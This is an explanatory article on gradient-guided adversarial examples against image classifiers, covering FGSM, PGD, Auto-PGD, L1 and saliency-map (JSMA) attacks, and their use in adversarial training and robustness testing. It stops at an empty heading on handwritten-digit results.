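# Gradient-guided adversarial examples: how they choose what to perturb, and how they are used to harden and test models

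## Adversarial examples and what an input gradient measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although its true label is still the same. The best-known one began as a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled correctly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shifted the photograph's colour values by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the network labelled the result a gibbon with high confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person. To choose the shift, the paper computed whether raising each colour value would increase or decrease the network's error, then moved that value in the direction that increased it.

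People attacked classifiers well before that. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy AI 100-2 E2025, traces the idea to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by editing the messages. Those early attackers could rewrite every character of an e-mail (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018, *Adversarial Examples*). In 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a neural network output a label of their choosing, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. Their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples". Biggio and colleagues independently developed a gradient-based search the same year. Goodfellow and his co-authors then replaced the slow search with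 a single gradient computation and offered an explanation of why it works.

### A classifier, its loss and two gradients

A classifier is a function f that takes a list of n numbers, x, and returns one of k labels. Each number is a feature, such as one colour value of one pixel or one sensor reading at one moment. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 features. The model uses its weights, θ, which it learns in training, to compute the label from the input.

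The loss, L(θ, x, y), is a single number that measures how badly the model's output fits the true label y. It is close to zero when the model gives y a high probability and large when the model gives nearly all the probability to another label. The loss changes smoothly with the weights and pixels, so it has derivatives that an algorithm can follow. Accuracy is a more natural measure of error, but it changes only when a prediction switches between right and wrong, which a tiny change to a weight or a pixel usually doesn't cause.

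Training uses the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, ∂L/∂θⱼ, to nudge each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, while the data stay fixed. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the derivatives with respect to the input, ∂L/∂xᵢ, to nudge each feature in the direction that raises the loss. These n derivatives make up the input gradient. It takes little computation, because backpropagation, the standard training procedure, already applies the chain rule backwards from the loss through the layers, computing the derivatives for each layer's weights along the way. Continuing past the first layer gives the derivatives for the input.

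Logistic regression, the simplest classifier with two labels, shows both gradients side by side. The model computes a score s = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant, and picks a label by the sign of s. With the labels written as y = +1 and y = −1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−ys)). Differentiating gives

∂L/∂w = −y · σ(−ys) · x  and  ∂L/∂x = −y · σ(−ys) · w,

where σ is the logistic function, so that σ(−ys) is the probability the model gives to the wrong label. The gradient for the weights is a multiple of the input. The gradient for the input is a multiple of the weights. An attacker who can compute the input gradient of this model has therefore read off, up to scale, which features the model relies on and in which direction.

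For any model, each entry of the input gradient is a rate: how much the loss rises per unit of change in one feature, starting from this particular input, with the other features held still. Write δ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds. For small δ,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ) δᵢ.

If the derivative of the loss with respect to one pixel value is 2, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. This approximation can fail for large changes, and a different image has a different gradient.

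### What counts as an adversarial example

Suppose a model f correctly classifies an input x with true label y, so f(x) = y. The perturbed input x + δ is an adversarial example if f(x + δ) ≠ y, its true label is still y, δ stays within a set budget, and x + δ is an input that could exist (for an image, one with every colour value between 0 and 1). An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues defines an adversarial example more loosely, as a modified test sample that makes a model misclassify or misbehave, with no condition on the size of the change. Counting a model's errors requires the stricter definition, because a model that answers "7" is correct if the perturbation has turned a 3 into a 7.

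Researchers rarely check the true label of each perturbed input by hand. They cap the size of δ and assume that the label survives below the cap. Four measures of size are in common use:

| Measure | What it is | Every one of 3,072 features moved by 8/255 | One feature moved from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed features | 3,072 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 96.4 | 1 |
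| L2 | Euclidean length: the root of the summed squares | 1.74 | 1 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.031 | 1 |

Mathematicians call such measures norms, although L0 is not strictly one. The two right-hand columns show why the choice matters. A slight change to every pixel is tiny in L∞ but as large as possible in L0, while a large change to a single pixel is the reverse. A limit ε on L∞ leads to dense attacks, which change every feature a little. A limit k on L0 leads to sparse attacks, which may change only a few features but can change those a lot.

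An attacker can either minimize the size of the perturbation or fix it in advance as a budget. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation with the smallest L2 length that produced a chosen wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues instead fixed the L∞ size and looked for the perturbation that raised the loss most.

### What does not count

Random noise can also make a model fail, but it must be much larger than an adversarial change. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the model still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Each adversarial change was enlarged until the model failed, so the meaningful result is the small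 size of the changes, not the 0% accuracy. For one network with two hidden layers, noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, while adversarial changes averaging 0.058 made it fail on every image.

A logistic regression model that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered test digits. These are ordinary mistakes rather than adversarial examples, because nobody perturbed the inputs. The same researchers also fed pure Gaussian noise to an MNIST network, which assigned some digit a probability above one half in 98.35% of cases. The network's confidence was misplaced, but the noise had no true label to preserve, so these inputs aren't adversarial examples either.

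Under distribution shift, the data a model receives in use differ from its training data, perhaps because of a new camera, a new hospital or brighter light. Nobody chooses the change to exploit the model's weaknesses, and it usually affects all inputs alike. Some researchers have treated adversarial examples as one kind of shift, but Serban and colleagues note that the common remedies for shift do not help against them, which is a good practical reason to treat the two separately.

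In the NIST taxonomy, a poisoning attacker tampers with the data or the model during training, whereas an evasion attacker modifies the inputs to a trained model in use. Adversarial examples are a form of evasion. A defender who adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to a training set is not poisoning it, although the files may look like poisoned data.

Some evasion attacks do not use gradients. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, apparently without using any optimisation.

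### What the attacker can see

An attacker needs the model's structure and weights to compute an input gradient. This is white-box access, though the NIST taxonomy defines the term more broadly as full knowledge of the system, including its training data and any defences. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and typically sends inputs to the model and observes its outputs, which may be a probability for each label or only the predicted label. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the structure but not the weights.

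White-box access is a strong assumption, because few outsiders have it to a commercial system. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attacks anyway is that they test a system against the worst case. A model's developer always has white-box access, so gradient-guided attacks are at least as useful to people who build models as to people who want to defeat them.

### Why many tiny changes add up

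Suppose an attacker may move each feature by at most ε and wants to push the score of a linear model, w·x + b, as far as possible. The perturbation adds w·δ, which is the sum of wᵢδᵢ over all features. Each term is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The total is then ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or

ε · m · n,

where m is the average absolute weight and n the number of features. This is the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. The largest single change stays at ε however many features there are, while the effect on the score grows with n.

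With n = 3,072, m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255 (about 3% of the range of a colour value), a feature of average weight moves the score by only 0.0003, but all the features together move it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. If the model had given the correct label a probability of 70%, that probability falls to 47% and the prediction becomes wrong. If it had given the correct label 95%, the probability falls only to 88% and the prediction stays correct. Whether the same ε changes the prediction therefore depends on the input's original margin.

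Random noise of the same size fails because its terms tend to cancel. If each feature moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, the expected effect on the score is zero. With all weights of size 0.01, the typical effect is ε · m · √n, about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller than the aligned change. The attacker's advantage comes entirely from knowing the signs of the weights, which the input gradient provides.

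The argument is exact for the model that classifies 3s and 7s. Changing each pixel by ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That ε would be large for a photograph, but MNIST pixels are close to pure black or white, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

Researchers dispute whether the argument carries over to deep networks, which are not linear. Szegedy's team had pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets in the space of inputs, hard to hit by random sampling. Goodfellow's team replied that the direction of the perturbation matters, rather than the exact point in that space. Designers build modern networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. When Goodfellow's team moved an image of a digit steadily along the attack direction, the network's scores changed in conspicuously straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a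 wide range of ε. The team also compared the mistakes of different models. When a deep network and a plain linear classifier both got an adversarial example wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure fell to 54.3% when a markedly non-linear type of network replaced the linear classifier. The team did not think that linearity explained all of the mistakes.

Later tests contradicted the strict form of the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traces those regions along a line between two inputs. Under the strict explanation, an image and its adversarial version would share a region. They did not, and the line between them crossed more regions than a line in a random direction did. This refutes the assumption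 that the network is linear over the whole distance. It is weaker evidence against the sum itself, because the network's output can still rise steadily across many regions if their slopes are similar.

A rival account, summarised in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), is that training data contain patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to people. A network learns these "non-robust features", and an attack alters them. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports a result that complicates this account. A single perturbation looks like static, but averaging the perturbations that many networks produced for one image revealed the shape of a frog. When this shape was subtracted from the original image, a network labelled the result an African chameleon with 81% confidence. At least some of the static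 is therefore structure that people can recognise, though the experiment does not rule out other causes.

None of these accounts has settled the matter, but an attack doesn't depend on which one is right. It only requires that the loss more or less keeps rising as the input moves a short distance along the gradient. This holds often enough in ordinarily trained networks that a single step, the fast gradient sign method, fooled most of the networks Goodfellow's team tried.

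### Two uses for an attack

One use of adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which a developer adds them to the training data with their correct labels so that the next version of the model resists them. Both the 2013 and the 2014 papers tried this.

Adversarial examples are also used to measure robustness. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after every attack the tester tried within the budget. The model of 3s and 7s had a clean accuracy of 98.4% and, at ε = 0.25, a robust accuracy of 1%. For a linear model, the measured robust accuracy is exact, because the attack is provably the most damaging one within the budget. For a deep network, it is an upper bound, because a better attack may lower it. A high figure can therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the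 attack was weak.

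## How an attack turns a gradient into a perturbation

The input gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each feature. To turn it into a perturbation, an attacker must also choose a norm to measure the size of the change. The same gradient can lead to a change in every feature under one norm and in only one feature under another.

### The best step under each norm

A small perturbation δ raises the loss by about g·δ, the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all features, where g is the input gradient. The attacker wants the δ of size at most ε that makes this sum largest. For example, an input with four features might have the gradient g = (0.5, −2, 0.1, 1), with ε = 0.1.

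Under L∞, each feature can change by up to 0.1, regardless of how much the others change. As with the linear model in the previous section, the attacker moves all four by the full 0.1, each in the direction of its gradient's sign. The predicted rise is 0.1 × (0.5 + 2 + 0.1 + 1) = 0.36.

Under L1, the features share a single limit on total change. Each unit of change produces a rise of 2 at the second feature and less anywhere else, so the attack changes only that feature, for a rise of 0.2. If several features tie for the largest gradient, any split of the change among them produces the same rise, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) points out.

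Under L2, the features also share one limit, but each change counts toward it by its square. Increasing a feature's change by the same amount again uses more of the limit each time, so the best step changes each feature in proportion to its gradient. That step is ε·g divided by the length of g. Here the length of g is 2.29, and the predicted rise is about 0.23.

These three formulas, which *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) sets side by side, are cases of a general one. The Lp norm of δ is the p-th root of Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ. A little more change in feature i adds gain at the rate |gᵢ| and uses up budget at a rate proportional to |δᵢ|ᵖ⁻¹. At the best perturbation the ratio of the two is the same for every feature, because otherwise the attacker could gain by moving some of the change from one feature to another. So |δᵢ| is proportional to |gᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). Scaling the result to size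 ε gives

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1),  where 1/p + 1/q = 1,

and putting this back into the sum gives

max g·δ = ε · ‖g‖_q.

‖g‖_q is the dual norm of the gradient. L1 and L∞ are each other's duals, and L2 is its own dual. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) derives the same result for any norm.

The exponent q − 1, which equals 1/(p − 1), controls how strongly the attack favours features with large gradients. A feature with twice the gradient of another gets twice the change at p = 2, four times the change at p = 1.5 and 1,024 times the change at p = 1.1.

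L0 has no dual, and without a further limit an attacker could change one feature without bound. With a cap c on each change, a feature contributes at most c|gᵢ|, so the best choice is the k features with the largest absolute gradients. (The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, the subject of the next section, ranks features by a more elaborate score.)

| Limit | Best perturbation | Predicted rise in loss |
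|---|---|---|
| L∞, ε = 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.36 |
| L2, ε = 0.1 | (0.022, −0.087, 0.004, 0.044) | 0.23 |
| L1, ε = 0.1 | (0, −0.1, 0, 0) | 0.20 |
| L0, one feature, capped at 0.4 | (0, −0.4, 0, 0) | 0.80 |

The last column isn't a fair comparison of the norms, because ε = 0.1 allows very different amounts of change under each. The L∞ perturbation changes the four features by a total of 0.4. Changing the second feature alone by 0.4 would raise the loss by 0.8, more than twice as much as the L∞ perturbation does. An attack therefore raises the loss most by concentrating the change when the total is limited, and by spreading it across features when the largest change to any one feature is limited.

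### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the L∞ step once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

The attacker runs the input through the model, computes the loss against the true label, backpropagates to the input and keeps only the sign of each derivative. The attacker then multiplies the signs by ε to get the perturbation and adds it to the input. If this pushes a feature outside its valid range, the attacker sets that feature to the nearest valid value. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass.

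Taking the sign discards nearly all of the gradient's information about which features matter. In the example, the third feature moves as far as the second, although it contributes only 0.01 of the predicted 0.36 and the second contributes 0.2. This is harmless under an L∞ limit, because leaving one feature unchanged doesn't allow larger changes to the others.

A single step is often enough against a model with no defence. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error of a softmax classifier, the version of logistic regression for more than two labels, to 99.9%. A deeper network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They also tried CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, where a network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images at ε = 0.1. (They had rescaled those pixel values beforehand, so this ε is not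 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.)

FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation exactly for logistic regression, but generally approximates it for a deep network. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that, for a smooth loss, the sign step under L∞ and the scaled gradient under L2 both fall short of the maximum loss by an amount of order ε². Halving ε cuts this shortfall to about a quarter, but at large ε it can be most of the predicted increase in loss.

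### Why several small steps beat one large one

Suppose the loss in the example is curved along the second feature, so that lowering that feature by t raises the loss by 2t − 5t², while the other three features still act linearly. The gradient at the starting point is unchanged, so an attacker who takes one step with an L1 budget of 0.4 uses all of it to lower the second feature and expects the loss to rise by 0.8. The actual rise is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, because the step goes past the maximum at t = 0.2 and the loss falls back to its starting value.

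An attacker who moves by 0.1 and then recomputes the gradient does better. The first step changes the second feature and raises the loss by 0.15. It also reduces the slope along that feature from 2 to 1, equal to the slope along the fourth, and changing the second feature further would reduce its slope again. Moving the fourth feature by the remaining 0.3 brings the total rise to 0.45. Recomputing the gradient changed both which features the attack perturbs and how far it moves them.

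*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows that the best perturbation for a curved loss still follows the general formula above, but with the gradient taken at the perturbed input, x + δ. Since δ now appears on both sides of the equation, an attacker can't compute it directly and has to approach it in repeated steps. In the example, the final gradient is (0.5, −1, 0.1, 1), and the attack has changed the second and fourth features, which tie for the largest absolute value.

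In real networks, the loss can curve so much that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide for choosing a perturbation. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found adversarial perturbations that pointed partly against this gradient, and the alignment weakened as the perturbations grew larger.

### Projected gradient descent

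Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a small gradient step and brings the result back inside the budget each time:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵗ⁾)) ).

Here α is the step size, ∇L(x⁽ᵗ⁾) is the input gradient at the current point, and Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the budget with the nearest allowed point. This is the L∞ version, and the L2 version steps along the scaled gradient instead. The attack increases the loss, but its name includes "descent" because optimisation problems are usually written as minimisations.

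The basic iterative method, an earlier attack by Kurakin and colleagues, starts at the original input and clips after each step (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*). PGD usually starts at a random point within the budget, so that different runs explore different parts of it.

If T steps of size α add up to less than ε, an attack that starts at the original input can't use its full budget. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026), which attacks time-series classifiers, therefore sets α between ε/T and ε. Mądry's team used 40 steps of 0.01 for ε = 0.3 on MNIST, and 7 steps of 2 for ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, with colour values from 0 to 255. Each step needs a backward pass through the model. To avoid these backward passes, Baronov's team trained a second network to produce a perturbation in a single forward pass.

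Projection brings a perturbation back within the limit ε. Under L∞, the attacker cuts each feature's change to at most ε in size. Under L2, the attacker scales any perturbation longer than ε down to length ε. The L1 projection subtracts the same amount from the size of every change and sets to zero any change smaller than that amount. With a limit of 0.4, it turns (0.02, −0.3, 0, 0.2) into (0, −0.25, 0, 0.15). This removal of small changes is one reason to expect sparse perturbations from an L1 limit.

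**Clipping to valid values.** An L∞ budget and a valid range both set an upper and a lower bound on each feature, so the attacker can apply one after the other without shrinking the perturbation more than necessary. Under the other norms, doing this can leave part of the budget unused.

An attacker using restarts reruns the whole procedure from new random points and counts the attack as successful if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended far apart, at perturbations nearly at right angles to one another, but the final losses for each image were similar. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

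They also attacked networks that they had trained to resist PGD, which shows what the extra steps and restarts buy:

| Attack | Accuracy on MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
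| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

Testing the CIFAR-10 network with FGSM alone would have overstated its accuracy under attack by more than ten percentage points. FGSM alone cut the accuracy of an undefended MNIST network of the same design from 99.2% to 6.4%, so more steps could not lower it much further.

The conjecture about PGD has only partly held up. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD with momentum, a variant that carries over part of the previous step, for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes. At every size, the loss levelled off below the value that a better step-size schedule reached. A loss that has stopped rising is therefore poor evidence that the attack has found the maximum.

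Croce and Hein's alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since the last check. After halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. With the usual loss, it beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models. The average gain was small, with average robust accuracy falling from 54.84% under the strongest single variant to 54.00% under Auto-PGD. In the same paper, they combined Auto-PGD with two existing attacks to form AutoAttack, a standard set of robustness tests.

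### Which loss to climb

Most attacks climb the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the true label. If z_i is the model's raw score for label i, the gradient of this loss is

−(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i,

with the sum running over the wrong labels. When the model is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every p_i is close to 0, so the whole gradient shrinks towards zero. A small gradient does no harm to a sign step. A gradient that the computer rounds to exactly zero has no sign, and the attack stops moving.

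A model's gradient can vanish without the model being any more robust. In the logistic regression of the previous section, a correct score of 5 multiplies the gradient by 0.0067. If a developer makes the weights and the constant 100 times larger, every predicted label stays the same, but the factor drops to about 10⁻²¹⁷, far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero in almost every entry. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the raw scores by a constant.

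One remedy, from Carlini and Wagner, is to maximize the difference between the highest score for a wrong class and the score for the true class, max z_i − z_y, which is positive exactly when the model is wrong. This difference still depends on the scale of the scores, so Croce and Hein divide it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores to get the difference of logits ratio. In their tests, attacks with the Carlini–Wagner loss did up to 21% worse than attacks with the ratio on some models, and never more than 5% better.

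### Valid ranges and the L1 limit

An L1 attack on an image often has to change several colour values, because each value must stay between 0 and 1. Without that limit, the best first-order step under L1 would change only one. A common L1 budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 12, and no value can change by more than 1, so using the full budget means changing at least 12 values. The valid range matters much less under L∞ with ε = 8/255, where it restricts only changes to values very near 0 or 1.

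*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) derives the best step when both limits apply. The attacker moves the feature with the largest gradient as far as its range permits, then does the same with the next largest until the budget runs out. Suppose the L1 budget is 0.4 and the second feature in the example has the value 0.15. It can fall by only 0.15, which adds 0.3 to the loss. The remaining 0.25 of the budget goes to the fourth feature, if it has room to rise, bringing the total increase in loss to 0.55. An attacker who ignored the range, lowered the second feature by 0.4 and then clipped the result would add only 0.3 to the loss and leave 0.25 of the budget unused.

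If the values of an image are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Croce and Hein prove that the best step at ε = 12 changes at least 18.5 features on average, and they find numerically that the average is above 2ε, or 24. This fits a rough calculation, since a feature can move by 0.5 on average and a total change of 12 would therefore cover about 24 features. That is less than 1% of the 3,072 features, so an L1 limit still leads to sparse changes, though they are far less sparse than the formula that ignores the 0-to-1 range implies.

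Earlier L1 versions of PGD projected onto the L1 limit first and clipped afterwards, which wastes budget, as in the example. Projecting onto both limits at once takes about as much computation and improved almost every attack Croce and Hein tried.

Moving one feature at a time is also slow. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) describes the plain L1 version of PGD as highly inefficient and proposes SLIDE, which moves a fixed share of the features at every step, choosing those with the largest gradients. Croce and Hein's attack, ℓ1-APGD, starts by moving a fifth of the features at once and narrows the selection as it goes. Its last updates move about 2ε features, although no rule in the algorithm sets that number. On a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist L2 attacks, SLIDE reduced accuracy from 89.1% on clean images to 32.3% in 100 steps, and ℓ1-APGD reduced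 it to 27.1%.

### How sparse attacks are between L1 and L2

According to the first-order formula, perturbations should become steadily more concentrated as p falls from 2 to 1. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang tested this in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (February 2026), using nine image classifiers. Five were convolutional networks (ResNet-18, -50 and -101, VGG-16 and -19), which build up an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Four were transformers (ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32, Swin-T v2 and Swin-S v2), which relate patches of the image to one another. Each classifier was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and collections of flower and German traffic sign images.

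They varied p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. A given ε means different things under different norms, so for each model, collection and p, they chose the ε that cut accuracy to a third of its normal level. This made all the attacks about equally damaging, so the comparison concerned only their shape.

For any p above 1, the formula changes every feature that has a nonzero gradient, if only slightly, so counting the changed pixels would be misleading. Duhme's team instead measured how unequal the changes were, using the Gini index, which is also used to measure income inequality, and the Hoyer measure, which is 0 if all changes are the same size and 1 if only one feature changes. In the four-feature example, the Hoyer measure is 0 for the L∞ step, 0.43 for L2, 0.73 for p = 1.5 and 1 for L1. The team also scored smoothness, mainly by how little blurring changes a perturbation.

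Sparsity generally rose as p fell, but not steadily. Both sparsity measures peaked around p = 1.3, and on adversarially trained models that peak was the highest value in the range. Smoothness increased with p and levelled off at about 1.4. Duhme's team then looked for the p that made the worst of the five scores as good as possible. It was close to 1.3 for convolutional networks and mostly between 1.4 and 1.5 for transformers, with more variation.

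The dip near p = 1 is weak evidence against the formula, because the team used ℓ1-APGD at p = 1 and an adaptive Frank–Wolfe method for every p above 1. They give this switch as the main reason for the irregularity. To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the norm, they compared ℓ1-APGD with the Frank–Wolfe method at p = 1.01, where the budgets are almost identical. ℓ1-APGD changed more pixels for most models, though the paper is inconsistent in one place about which method is sparser. The sparsity of an L1 attack therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the norm.

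Adversarial training altered the pattern of perturbation more than the choice of algorithm did. The team trained a second set of models on batches that were three-quarters adversarial examples, drawing p at random between 1 and 2 for each example. Attacks with p near 1 had to change almost the whole image to cut these models' accuracy to a third. ℓ1-APGD had concentrated its changes on the pictured object more than the Frank–Wolfe method did against the first set of models, but this difference largely disappeared against the second.

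Duhme and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects especially well against sparse attacks. Part of the effect may come from how they set the budget ε. A more robust model needs a larger budget before its accuracy falls to a third, and since no pixel can leave its valid range, the attack has to spread a larger L1 budget over more pixels. A comparison at equal budgets would show how much of the effect remains.

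## Choosing features with a saliency map

Under an L0 limit, the simplest attack changes the k features with the largest loss gradients. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) also changes only a few features, but it scores each one by its effect on all of the model's outputs. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced JSMA as a targeted attack toward a label t.

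### The matrix of output derivatives

A classifier with N labels has N outputs, F₁ to F_N. The Jacobian is the table of all the derivatives ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ, with one row per output and one column per feature. For a digit image with 784 pixels and ten labels, it has 7,840 entries. A loss gradient is a weighted sum of the rows, so it has only one number per feature. Because the Jacobian keeps the outputs separate, an attacker can use it to tell whether brightening a certain pixel would push a 4 towards a 9 or towards a 7.

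Papernot's team illustrated the idea with a network small enough to plot. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output, so its Jacobian has only two entries. The team trained it to output the logical AND of its rounded inputs. For the input (1, 0.37) the network outputs 0.11, and for (1, 0.43) it outputs 0.95. Both inputs round to (1, 0), whose AND is 0, so (1, 0.43) is an adversarial example. Between the two points the output rises by an average of 14 per unit of change in the second input. The derivative is small when either input is close to 0, so an attacker who starts from (1, 0) needs a much larger change than one who starts from (1, 0.4).

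### The saliency score

To reach label t, the attacker needs output t to rise and the other outputs to fall. Two numbers describe what raising feature i does:

aᵢ = ∂F_t/∂xᵢ  and  bᵢ = Σ_{j≠t} ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ.

The saliency score is

Sᵢ = aᵢ · |bᵢ| if aᵢ > 0 and bᵢ < 0, and 0 otherwise.

Because the score is a product, a feature needs both effects to rank highly. A feature with a = 10 and b = −0.1 scores 1, while one with a = 2 and b = −2 scores 4. An attacker who prefers to lower feature values reverses both sign conditions.

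Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so JSMA adds the derivatives of two pixels and scores them as a pair. In the paper's example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1. Raising it would increase the target output a lot, but it fails because it would also increase the other outputs slightly. Another pixel has a = −0.5 and b = −6, and it fails because it would lower the target output slightly. Together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which gives a score of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55. Larger groups would offset such failures even more often, but there are far more of them to score.

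### The greedy loop

JSMA repeats four steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current input.
2. Score every pair of features that is still available, and take the pair with the highest score.
3. Add θ to both features, and drop any feature that has reached the end of its valid range.
4. Stop if the model outputs t, if the attack has used up its cap Υ on the share of changed features, or if no features are left.

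For digits, Papernot's team set θ = +1, which turns every chosen pixel fully white and so uses each pixel at most once. They capped the share of changed pixels, Υ, at 14.5%, because higher caps hardly raised the success rate. In a 784-pixel image, this allows 56 rounds of two pixels each, or 112 changed pixels.

A smaller θ spreads the change over more pixels. Wiyatno and Xu measured this on MNIST in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018), using a variant of JSMA described below. At θ = 1, the attack changed 14.9 pixels on average, with an L2 length of 3.04. At θ = 0.1, with each pixel's change limited to 0.5, it changed 31.5 pixels, but the L2 length fell to 1.71.

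The loop never backtracks, so a pixel changed early on still counts against the cap even if the change turns out to be useless. Later sparse attacks, such as sparse PGD and σ-zero, can revise their selection.

### Probabilities or raw scores

The paper writes its formulas in terms of the model's output probabilities. Taken literally, they make the saliency map redundant. Probabilities always add up to 1, so whatever one label gains the others must lose, and bᵢ = −aᵢ for every feature. The score then reduces to

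Sᵢ = aᵢ² if aᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise.

This ranks features exactly as the gradient of the target's probability does. The best pair is the two features with the largest positive derivatives, so searching the pairs is unnecessary. The pixels in the paper's example also could not exist, because the derivatives 5 and 0.1 do not add up to zero.

The implementation avoids this problem because it differentiates the network's last hidden layer, which has ten units, one per digit. Softmax turns the values of these units into probabilities, so the values are the raw scores z of the previous section, also known as logits. Raw scores do not have a fixed sum, so a and b can carry separate information. Papernot's team chose this layer because softmax produces extreme derivatives, which make the saliency map less accurate. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*,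 named the two versions JSMA-Z, for raw scores, and JSMA-F, for probabilities. They also confirmed with Papernot's team that it had switched to JSMA-F to test its own defence, defensive distillation.

Wiyatno and Xu's results cast doubt on the idea that raw scores rank features better than probabilities do. They ran both versions without limiting the number of changed pixels, and for each image they counted only the target that took the fewest rounds. On MNIST, the attack that brightens pixels changed an average of 17.9 features with probabilities and 52.0 with raw scores. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 15.5 and 42.2. Ranking features by the plain gradient of the target's probability therefore took about a third as many changes as ranking them by the full saliency score.

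Raw scores do help when the probabilities are saturated. Defensive distillation trains a network on another network's output probabilities, and divides the raw scores by a temperature T during training but not afterwards. At a high T, the finished network's probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that their gradients nearly vanish. The results above come from networks with T = 1, which offers no defence. At T = 100, JSMA with probabilities fooled the MNIST network on 0.1% of the images it had classified correctly and the CIFAR-10 network on 4.5%. With raw scores, it succeeded on every image in both collections. Croce and Hein fixed the same numerical failure by dividing a model's raw scores by a constant.

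### Results on handwritten digits

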